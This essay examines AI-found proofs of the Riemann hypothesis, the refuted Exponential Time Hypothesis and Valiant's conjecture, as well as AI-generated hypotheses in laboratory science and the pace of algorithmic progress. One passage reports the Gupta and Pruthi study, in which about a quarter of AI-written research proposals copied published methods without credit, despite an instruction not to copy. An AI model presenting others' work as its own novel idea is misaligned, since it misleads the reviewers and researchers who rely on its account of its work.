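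The original Lean proof had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Within five days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein and others ran both versions through several independent proof checkers, and every check passed.

Zador reports in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that experts have so far identified no new kind of mathematics in the proof. That judgement is provisional, because Aaronson expects people to take years to work through the ideas. It also does not show that people could easily have found the proof. Many of the best mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis over more than 150 years, and most of the ingredients had existed for decades. The hard part was finding the right combination, and Alpöge considered Claude's choice of √*X* surprising enough to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

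The proof also doesn't show what AI could have done without an expert. Alpöge says that he guided Claude to the right setting and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. OpenAI's work contributed too. The timeline in the announcement begins with a Stepanov-style argument from the release of 6 October and ends with the complete proof on 16 November.

### A map of five proofs

Mathematicians, including Terence Tao, have often said that proofs found with AI draw on more areas of mathematics than human proofs do. Zador compared two AI proofs with three human ones, including Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The AI proofs were of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

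Zador grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and assigned each file of a Lean proof to one of them. He then calculated two measures. The first, the effective number of fields, accounts for how evenly a proof's steps are spread across fields. If 100 steps fall equally into four fields, the number is 4, but if 97 fall into one field and one into each of the others, it is only slightly above 1. The second is the share of links that join steps in different fields, where a link means that one step uses another.

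The Riemann proof came first on both measures, with 12 fields and 29 per cent of links crossing between them. This supports what mathematicians had said, but 29 per cent is well below the 92 per cent (11/12) that would cross if the steps were spread evenly over 12 fields and linked at random. Most of the proof is therefore ordinary work within a field, with unusually many connections to other fields.

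The comparison is rough. Zador, who is not a mathematician, had a computer sort the files by their names and the names of the results in them, and the sorting was cruder for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. The comparison also covers only five proofs, of different theorems. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis might need many fields whether a human or an AI found it. Breadth also depends on how someone writes the Lean code, and a proof that can shrink more than two-hundredfold in five days may use a different mix of fields afterwards. A fairer test would compare human and AI proofs of the same theorem.

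### What experts predicted

Tao said in March 2026 that a problem like the Riemann hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had connected before. According to Zador, Tao said on a podcast in October that the Riemann hypothesis was still beyond current AI and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later. Tao was badly wrong about the date, but he may have been right in March about the kind of proof, since what experts have seen so far fits a new connection between areas.

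Other forecasts were also far too late. Mowshowitz reports that the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was in the 2040s as recently as July and 2035 a week before the announcement, although many forecasters there rarely update their predictions. Aaronson was more careful. When someone asked him at a dinner the night before the announcement whether AI would need several more years to prove the hypothesis, he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

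In May, Bubeck played down the novelty of the unit distance result, but in October he called a later OpenAI result in computer science the biggest surprise in 20 years, according to 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026). The comments are compatible because the later one was about the answer, which can be surprising whether or not the methods are new.

In 2022 the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of one of his proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admitted he had not imagined that within five years AI would also find the proofs. He still believed that settling whether P equals NP would take new techniques that AI would not come up with on its own. Less than three weeks later, AI systems solved the algebraic version of that problem. The newspaper article *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (Zhang,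 2026) reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge said the solution went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques, while Varun Kanade of Oxford thought P versus NP would still need new methods.

### The problems AI did not solve

Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that OpenAI's October release solved 372 major problems, under 10 per cent of those its system had tried. The system must therefore have tried more than 3,720. A list of AI successes that leaves out the failures can't show how often AI succeeds, just as a list of famous multiples can't show how common multiples are.

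Earlier rates were lower. A team led by Google DeepMind went through 700 Erdős problems in January, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. In May another DeepMind team solved 9 of 353, or 2.5 per cent, at a few hundred dollars per problem. If each attempt cost $300, each solution cost about $12,000. The problems differed in difficulty, so these rates are a poor measure of progress. AI suits this kind of search even at low success rates, because a company can run 39 attempts in parallel to get one solution, while a mathematician can't spend months on each of 39 problems to solve one.

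Some problems that AI appeared to solve had already been solved. On Christmas morning in 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, posted an AI solution to an Erdős problem, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Barreto and Price had also noticed that the model made little headway if they told it that nobody knew the answer, and did better if they made the problem sound easier than it was. This may be because the model learned from the writing of people, who can also be held back by believing that a problem is hard.

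Claude had also failed at the Riemann hypothesis in August. It tried 650 ideas that did not work, then used about 60 copies of itself on a related problem and raised the minimum share of zeros proven to lie on Riemann's line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. The number theorist James Maynard told Scientific American that there was "no pathway" from those approaches to the hypothesis. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic did not expect them to lead to a proof either. The proof that followed three months later took a different route. Even a correct judgement that one approach will fail is poor evidence about how soon another will succeed.

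In all these cases, people had already chosen the question and stated it precisely. The proposed 1911 test is harder in this respect, because Einstein also had to decide what needed explaining. In July, an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. Afterward, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that attempts to get machines to ask mathematical questions had gone badly. Red Sky Alliance's *Solving an Old Math Problem* quotes him as saying that the questions are "either boring or obviously true or obviously false".

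### Whether a proof without understanding is enough

Zador reports that many mathematicians call such proofs sterile because they settle a question without giving anyone new understanding. A version of this objection in The Spectator Australia holds that a good proof also explains why a statement is true and how it connects to others. On this view, mathematics could lose something valuable if it became a collection of proofs that only computers can check.

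The objection matters for recombination because people can't reuse an idea they don't understand. Understanding can come quickly. Number theorists had worked through the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, but they already knew many of its techniques. The Unique Games proof may take much longer to understand, since Moshkovitz found little in the paper to help readers. Until people understand a proof, AI systems could be reusing methods from it that no person fully understands.

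### Two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether all the conditions in a list, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", can be met by setting each variable to true or false. With *n* variables there are 2*ⁿ* possible settings. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that for some fixed *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, so exponential growth is unavoidable. Hundreds of later results relied on this assumption.

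In October 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic proved it false. Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, the number of steps is at most

2^O(*n* log log *n* / √(log *n*))

where O allows for a constant multiplier. The fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*. It shrinks very slowly, from about 0.71 for a million variables to 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰, using natural logarithms. Fortnow expects that the method will never beat the programs people already use for such problems.

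Anthropic's paper, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that a Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October, without human input, while producing 14 million tokens of output. OpenAI's paper is dated 25 October. 新智元 reports that the companies announced their refutations on the same day, and Fortnow notes that Anthropic's paper came out after OpenAI's. Anthropic posted its paper to the preprint site Hexagon at 05:12 UTC on 27 October, still the evening of 26 October in California.

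Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent and concurrent. If its date is right, Claude had the algorithm before OpenAI published anything, so it cannot have got the idea from OpenAI's announcement. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the date, as they once had only GCHQ's word that it had invented public-key cryptography. Simpler proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali appeared within two days of the announcements, but they were not further independent discoveries, just as the American confirmations of fission were not.

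The 92 references in Anthropic's paper range from standard work on 3-SAT to the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system. One is a 2024 paper proving that two conjectures cannot both be true. One of those conjectures also assumed that a problem is hard, so researchers already had a public clue that such assumptions might fail. Both companies' models could have learned from that paper.

### Two proofs that VP and VNP differ

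On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979, and OpenAI released its own later that day. The conjecture compares two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In a 20 × 20 table, each is a sum of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. Because of the minus signs, a computer can find the determinant in a few thousand steps. The best known methods for the permanent take about a million steps, and that number roughly doubles with each extra row and column.

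VP is, roughly, the class of formulas that a small network of additions and multiplications can compute. VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent. Valiant conjectured that the two classes differ, so that any such network for the permanent must eventually grow faster than every fixed power of *n*. Both companies proved this, with different minimum sizes, as Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports:

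| Company | Minimum size of the network | Rewritten as a power of *n*, ignoring constants | That power when *n* is a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | exp(Ω((log *n*)^(4/3))) | *n*^((log *n*)^(1/3)) | 2.4 |
| OpenAI | exp(Ω((log *n*)^(5/4))) | *n*^((log *n*)^(1/4)) | 1.9 |

Here Ω means "at least some constant times". In both cases the exponent of *n* grows without limit, which is enough to prove the conjecture, but Anthropic's bound is stronger. Neither proof settles whether P equals NP. Aaronson's confidence that they differ dropped from 97 to 95 per cent after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved, and he has now raised it to 96.

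新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) says the two proofs were released at 05:43 and 09:30 Beijing time on 24 November, 3 hours and 47 minutes apart. From a first look, Aaronson thought their techniques were similar. Both use a complicated compression step and finish with diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Zhang reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, which fits their different bounds.

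OpenAI probably already had a proof of Valiant's conjecture and released it when Anthropic published its paper. It almost certainly did not start after seeing that paper, because its proof came with about 440,000 lines of Lean. For comparison, OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes proof, cited in *Revisiting my master's thesis with AI* (Shepherd, 2026), says that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

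### Two papers from the same model

The unclonable encryption papers have the clearest common origin. Quantum information can't be copied perfectly, and unclonable encryption uses this to stop anyone from turning an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read once the key is known. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord set out the modern framework in 2019. The known methods were either inefficient or secure only under extra assumptions, and researchers wanted one with neither problem.

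Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* describes how two groups solved an open problem using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Amit Sahai, a professor in Los Angeles, had heard the same talk about the problem in Berkeley earlier that month. Ragavan had the model work in two-hour stretches and redirected it when necessary. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth used a system built in Los Angeles to help AI models propose and criticise solutions. Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time, and Ragavan submitted his at 1:53 p.m. that day. Neither paper was public at the time.

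Just before posting, Ananth remembered seeing the model's first proposed construction elsewhere. Broadbent and several collaborators had published essentially the same one earlier that year. The new papers proved that it gave the stronger security researchers wanted. Broadbent said that in hindsight it was "an obvious thing to look into". Two groups found it within about two weeks of the talk, so it was clearly within reach of anyone with the question and the model. Ragavan had tried the problem without success a couple of years earlier, which suggests that much of the later success was due to the model.

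### How independent the discoveries were

| Result | Possible shared causes | What was separate |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Published literature, a famous target | Companies, models and, by Anthropic's account, the discovery |
| VP and VNP | Published literature, a famous target, recent progress on the permanent | Companies, models, bounds and some key steps |
| Unclonable encryption | The same model, talk and published construction | Researchers and working methods |

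None of these pairs was as independent as Ellis and Merkle were in public-key cryptography. The two unclonable encryption papers used the same model, so they show that the result did not depend on one group's way of using it, but not whether a different model would have found it.

The models from OpenAI and Anthropic are separate systems, but they learn from much the same mathematics, so both can use the same clues in the literature and may repeat the same mistakes. If both make the same discovery, that is weaker evidence that searchers in general could have made it than if two people with different training had done so. It is still good evidence that a rival company with a similar model could have made it.

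Researchers are also more likely to duplicate each other's work when they share targets. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website lists more than a thousand Erdős problems, and Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford told Quanta Magazine that AI laboratories realised it could serve as a benchmark. Every complexity theorist already knew Valiant's conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis without such a list. Structural biologists also race one another because they share targets.

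News of progress can point rivals to a problem even if it doesn't contain the solution. OpenAI's October release included a stronger lower bound for computing the permanent using determinants, the first improvement on the quadratic bound. Anyone who read it could see that progress had begun on problems close to Valiant's conjecture. Information might also pass between groups in less visible ways. Shepherd reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work had drawn on private sessions that he and Alpöge had held with Codex, an OpenAI tool. If a company's models could learn from its users' unpublished work, two results that look independent might have the same source.

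The small gaps between announcements are weak evidence of when the discoveries happened. If two companies each released a proof at a random moment in the same year, there would be less than a one in a thousand chance of the releases falling within 3 hours and 47 minutes of each other, but a company about to lose priority has an obvious reason to publish at once. Claude had its 3-SAT algorithm about ten days before Anthropic posted the paper, so the discoveries may have been days or weeks apart.

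Counting how often companies solve the same problems would be a better test than comparing dates. If a second company tried every problem on OpenAI's October list and solved a random tenth of them, it would repeat about 37 of OpenAI's 372 results. Repeating 200 would mean that either the two systems have similar strengths or the same problems are easy for both. Telling these explanations apart would also require a system trained on different texts, and each company would have to publish the problems it tried and failed to solve.

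## AI-generated hypotheses in laboratory science

Testing a hypothesis about a drug or a bacterium takes much longer than checking a Lean proof by computer, and a laboratory can test only a few. Someone therefore has to pick the promising ones before any experiments are run, and the evidence so far suggests that neither people nor AI systems do this well.

### How experts rated ideas before anyone tried them

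The most careful comparisons of human and AI ideas come from research on language models, where an experiment needs little more than a computer. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 researchers $300 each to write a project proposal. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model long since superseded, wrote proposals on the same seven topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and 79 reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing which ones the AI had written.

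The AI proposals scored 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a gap of about 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores follow bell curves, a random review of an AI idea would give a higher novelty score than a random review of a human idea about five times in eight. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when each idea counted once. They scored slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

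The comparison somewhat favoured the agent, which generated 4,000 short ideas per topic and entered only those it ranked highest. The 49 people submitted ideas closer to their ordinary work. Of these people, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of their own past ideas.

The reviewers also agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance. Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, and the other half agreed with those choices 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best AI judge reached 53 per cent.

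### What changed when researchers carried the ideas out

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 other researchers and gave each of them one of these ideas at random. Humans had written 19 of the ideas and the AI agent had written 24. The researchers could adjust the details of the experiments but not the central method. Each spent an average of 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. New reviewers then scored the papers and code blind.

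| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost 1.98 points overall and the human ideas 0.63. If both kinds really lost value equally, a difference that large would occur about four times in a thousand. The evidence that the human ideas were better in the end is less clear. They scored higher on all four measures, but none of the differences was significant when each idea had one average score. Some were significant when Si and colleagues counted all 181 reviews separately, but that test is weaker because reviews of the same project are not independent.

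The drop probably has more to do with how the agent chose its entries than with poor execution. Researchers spent about 19 fewer hours on the AI ideas, but reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. If you rank hundreds of proposals by how good they look, the winners will include many that look better than they are. The people who wrote one idea each weren't choosing from hundreds, and they may have dropped ideas they knew from experience would fail.

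On most measures, an idea's score as a proposal was only weakly related to its score as a finished project. In mathematics, a proof checker can identify the successes, but in laboratory science, generating ten times as many ideas helps only if someone can pick out the good ones or test them all.

In the two studies, people took 5.5 hours on average to write a proposal and 103 hours to carry one out. A machine that supplied proposals instantly would therefore save about 5 per cent of the total time, even in these projects, which needed no animals, chemicals or patients.

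### Proposals that copied published work

The 2024 reviewers spent about half an hour on each review and assumed the proposals were honest. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to assume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to look for the earlier work behind them. The experts often spent more than an hour on a document, then scored its overlap with earlier work. The highest score meant that the method matched a published one step by step, and the second-highest meant that the document borrowed significantly from existing work. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the researchers who wrote the earlier papers whether they agreed.

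Twelve of the 50 documents (24 per cent) received one of these two scores and the source authors agreed. Counting unconfirmed claims, the figure was 36 per cent. In the published version, Gupta and Pruthi add that another 32 per cent partly overlapped with earlier work. None of the copied documents credited its source, although the agent was instructed not to copy the papers it retrieved. Forty of the 50 came from the agent in the 2024 study, so some of what reviewers judged novel there was probably other people's work that they hadn't read.

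With only 50 documents, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. Before the main study, the first author had examined ten examples and marked six as copies. If all six stayed in the final count, only six of the other 40 documents, or 15 per cent, were confirmed copies.

A peer reviewer objected that without human papers for comparison, nobody could tell whether 24 per cent was unusual. Gupta and Pruthi responded by searching the peer reviews of 990 human papers from 2016 and 2017 for complaints of plagiarism, and found rates between 0.8 and 6.3 per cent at four conferences. The true human rate is probably higher, because Gupta and Pruthi themselves argue that ordinary reviewers like these miss this kind of copying. The team behind the AI Scientist, another system whose output the pair examined, replied that human authors often leave out similar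 references.

The study also can't distinguish copying from rediscovery. A language model may have learned a method from the original paper, or it may have combined the same parts without having seen the result. To tell which, one would need to know whether the paper was in the model's training data or among the papers it retrieved. Historians can look at notebooks and letters to answer the same question about people, as they did for Darwin and Wallace.

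### The bacterial tails

The best-known rediscovery by an AI system concerns stretches of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and use viruses to spread. A phage, a virus that infects bacteria, has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that injects it, and each kind of tail fits only some bacteria. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* describes the puzzle of how these stretches of DNA had spread to many different bacteria when they carry instructions for heads but not for tails.

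José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London found that the elements attach tails from different phages to their own heads, which lets them enter different species. While the team held the result back because of a pending patent, it put the question to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several language-model agents propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system took two days, and its top-ranked hypothesis was that the elements interact with diverse phage tails to widen their host range. Costa called it "a mirror of the experimental results" in Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025).

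Much of the answer was already in print. In 2017, *Pirating conserved phage mechanisms promotes promiscuous staphylococcal pathogenicity island transfer* concluded that related elements probably cross between species constantly in nature. *Hijacking the Hijackers*, from 2019, described such elements travelling in particles made of phage proteins and moving between genera, which are broader groups than species. In 2023 the Imperial team published a paper on how the tailless elements take phage tails, which was included in the material given to the system. The blog post *ay ay ay ai* confirms that the laboratory already knew where the tails came from and was puzzled only by the wide range of hosts. The remaining step was to suppose that the elements could use tails from many phages. Penadés said that everything had been published, "but in different bits".

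The step had still taken the team a long time. In 2023 the researchers thought that an element could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell, and they learned later that it can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have succeeded because it overlooked this supposed limit. If so, the case resembles, on a smaller scale, the discovery of fission, where a shared belief held up several good laboratories. A searcher that doesn't share the belief is useful in such cases, even if it has no good reason for ignoring it.

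A system built from general-purpose language models found the answer in two days, once somebody had posed the question and collected the relevant papers. This is good evidence that the discovery was accessible, and any other group with a similar system could probably have made it.

It is much weaker evidence that the system had an insight of its own, mainly because of what the system was given, which Horizons lists as the research question, Costa's introduction and his list of references. People who already know the answer tend to write an introduction that leads towards it, and their reference list separates the relevant papers from the rest of biology. The clues in Hla's relativity experiment had the same weakness. Nobody gave the same material to microbiologists who hadn't heard the result, so we don't know how many would have guessed it within two days. One success, on a question chosen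 by the people who had solved it, also can't show how often the system succeeds.

Imperial College London's *‘Microbial piracy’ uncovers new way to fight drug-resistant infections* contrasts years of laboratory work with the few days Google's AI system took. The comparison can mislead because most of the laboratory work went into establishing that the idea was true, and the system did none of that work. If Penadés and Costa had received the hypothesis at the start, they would have avoided some false starts but still had to do the experiments.

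Co-Scientist also generated four other hypotheses. Penadés thought all of them made sense, and his team began working on one it had never considered. If experiments confirm that hypothesis, the result will be better evidence of the system's ability than the famous match, because nobody knew the answer when the system generated the hypothesis.

### Drugs and materials

Drug repurposing, or finding a new use for an existing drug, is close to pure recombination because both the drug and the disease are already known. Chemistry World's *Could AI research assistants speed up scientific discovery?* gives it as an example of what Co-Scientist and Robin, a system from the research laboratory FutureHouse, can do. Both have proposed drugs that worked in tests on cells. Robin's best-known candidate is ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that it proposed for a common cause of blindness in old age.

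Google's researchers asked Co-Scientist for existing drugs that would stop the growth of cells from acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and for the doses to test. Laboratory evidence already supported some of its suggestions, such as binimetinib, but the researchers classed others, such as KIRA6, as completely new for this disease. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) notes that the researchers tested candidates and drug combinations in vitro, meaning on cells outside the body. Many substances kill cancer cells in vitro but never become treatments, and the paper warns against mistaking an idea that is ready to test for a broader discovery.

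A confirmation rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Suppose an AI system ranks 2,000 drugs, specialists choose ten from the top of its list, and four of the ten work in cells. That is 40 per cent of the drugs tested but only 0.2 per cent of the drugs ranked, and the specialists deserve some of the credit. If specialists working alone succeed with 30 per cent of their choices, they would get four or more out of ten about 35 per cent of the time. Few tests have been large enough to show whether adding the AI does better than that. Si and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that earlier studies, including the first reports on Co-Scientist and Robin, had tested only one or two AI ideas each, too few to support any statistical conclusion.

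Materials science has larger numbers, but they depend on what counts as success. In 2023 a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, working from computer predictions that included some from Google DeepMind, reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. But Robert Palgrave of University College London found in a 2024 analysis that none of the materials was new (Griffin, 2025, *Google’s latest AI upgrade gives scientists superpowers*). Much of the argument was about whether the materials had been correctly identified, because an X-ray pattern may not distinguish a predicted compound, with its atoms in a fixed order, from a known one with the same atoms mixed at random. The robots may have been good at making materials even if the predictions were of little use for finding new ones.

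### Many users of the same model

If many laboratories ask one system similar questions, they may all get the same answer. Si and colleagues' 2024 agent generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 were distinct, even though each request listed the titles of its earlier ideas and asked it to avoid them. That number depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as duplicates, but the agent was clearly running out of new ideas.

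Gupta and Pruthi compared the titles and abstracts of AI-written and human papers on the same topics. The spread of the AI-written ones was 81 per cent of the human spread for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 72 per cent for GPT-4o. Some narrowing is to be expected, since the human papers had many authors and each set of AI papers came from one model. The comparison is still relevant here because a popular model can take the place of many separate authors. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) focuses on whether the whole range of AI ideas resembles the range in human papers. An average novelty score does not measure that range, because a thousand users could each receive the same highly original idea.

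Ranking ideas increases the overlap between laboratories. If five laboratories each choose one of 200 distinct ideas at random, the chance that at least two choose the same one is about 5 per cent. If they choose at random from the same ten highest-ranked ideas, the chance rises to about 70 per cent.

Those figures come from older models given identical instructions. Real users ask different questions and have their own unpublished data, which should make their results more varied. But the number of people sharing one system is growing. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (May 2026) presented the system as a partner for researchers in the life sciences and beyond, and individual scientists can now use it. In mathematics, two groups that used the same model to solve the same problem lost little by duplicating each other's work. But if five laboratories each spend a year on the same protein, four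 years of work are lost, except for the value of checking one another's results.

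## How fast automated research could go

Automated research could have its largest effect on AI research, because any improvement to AI systems also improves the automated researchers. The history of AI includes discoveries made more than once and steps that only one group seems to have taken. Since 2025, several teams have tried to measure which steps mattered most.

### How researchers found AI's main methods

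Nearly all neural networks learn through backpropagation. A network contains adjustable numbers called weights, and training it requires knowing how a small change in each weight would change the error in its output. Testing a million weights one at a time would take a million runs of the network. Backpropagation calculates all of these effects with about as much computation as a few runs, by working backwards from the error using a rule of calculus that Leibniz knew.

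In the early 1960s, engineers planning flight paths used the backward calculation now known as backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, described it in general form in his 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors. Paul Werbos worked it out in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and later applied it to neural networks. David Rumelhart, David Parker and Yann LeCun each discovered it independently in the first half of the 1980s, and a 1986 paper by Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous. This counts as a multiple discovery by a fairly strict standard. Even so, the famous paper came sixteen years after Linnainmaa's thesis, mainly because few people worked on neural networks in the 1970s and computers were too slow to make them useful.

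Eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Its main component is attention, which lets a network draw on every word in a passage when it processes any one of them. Other researchers had introduced attention for translation in 2014. Two other components, which keep deep networks trainable, date from 2015 and 2016. Most translation systems at the time read a sentence one word at a time and used attention as an aid. The Google team kept the attention but removed the word-by-word reading, so a computer could process all the words at once. A month earlier, a team at Facebook had replaced word-by-word reading with a different technique. Nobody is known to have invented the transformer independently, but anyone who was close would have stopped when the Google paper appeared, as we would expect from Merton's argument about singletons.

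Five companies released reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, within six months. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba followed in November, Google in December and Anthropic in February 2025. The main technique was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers.

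Four of the five companies had seen OpenAI's model before producing their own, so five results in six months are not a clear case of multiple independent discovery. OpenAI kept its method secret, but it announced that scores rose steadily with more training of this kind and more computing time per answer. Its rivals therefore knew that the approach worked, much as other governments knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. OpenAI later said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models, which would be more direct copying.

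Some of the work was independent. DeepSeek had published the training algorithm behind its R1 model in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and another Chinese company, Moonshot, both published accounts of training reasoning models without the elaborate search methods that many researchers had expected to need. Neither could have read the other's paper first, so this simplification is a better example of multiple discovery than the reasoning model itself.

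### A few large steps or many small ones

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates, which imply that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. This decline could come from a steady supply of small improvements or from a few big ones.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, started from an earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern transformer, undid its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed. Most of the improvements reduced computation by less than a factor of two. Their gains also overlapped, so the combined improvement over the older design was 7.9-fold, rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate measurements.

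They then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the older networks that read one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. Switching from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7. These multiply to about 1,300, which leaves a factor of 2.6 for everything else they counted.

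Researchers found the better balance by correcting a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, advised that a company with ten times as much computation should use a model about 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow by about the same factor. As with fission, a shared belief held back several capable groups, this time for two years instead of four.

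Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains to these two steps (measured in logarithms, since the gains multiply), but that figure depends on a long extrapolation. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, while leading models in 2023 had hundreds of billions or more. They also don't know which companies followed the 2020 advice.

A later study, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), took the transformer as given and got a different result. It collected a public model recipe and a public set of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and tested them on fairly easy questions. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times more efficient,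 which is nearly a doubling every year.

Patel and Han suspect that this understates the work on models, much of which made very large training runs possible. Selecting data carefully may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poor text as well as good. But if data did drive much of the progress, that favours automation. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to them that many of the improvements look like things an automated researcher could find by changing the data, training a model and keeping whatever helps.

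The two studies cover different periods and model sizes, so they don't contradict each other. The transformer combined known parts, yet it contributed more than all the small improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested. Much of its value appears only in large training runs, so someone with few chips could have invented it and seen little reason to continue. Making a discovery in this field therefore depends partly on having enough computing power to recognise it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes sudden, broad improvements in algorithms as rare but impossible to rule out, and adds that putting one to use might take years.

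### Ideas multiply faster than tests

In his 1998 paper *Recombinant Growth*, the economist Martin Weitzman modelled new ideas as combinations of old ones. A hundred ideas make 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, and 200 ideas make 19,900. Doubling the number of ideas roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so ideas to try soon become plentiful. The limit on growth is then the capacity to turn possible ideas into working ones.

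Suppose researchers start with 100 ideas and can test 4,950 pairs of ideas a year, and 2 per cent of pairs yield a new idea. In the first year they test every pair and gain about 100 ideas. They then have 14,950 untested pairs, which take three years to test and bring the total to about 500 ideas. Those 500 ideas make more than 100,000 further pairs, which would take about 21 years to test. The number of untested pairs grows rapidly, but researchers keep gaining about 100 ideas a year until their testing capacity increases.

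AI could help by choosing which combinations to test. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2023) models a search, such as for a drug built from *N* possible parts. Each part is either in or out, so there are 2ᴺ combinations, or about a billion for 30 parts. A predictive model, which could be theory, human intuition or AI, gives each combination a probability of success. The searcher tests the most promising combination first and works down the list, stopping at a success or when the next test would cost more than its expected return.

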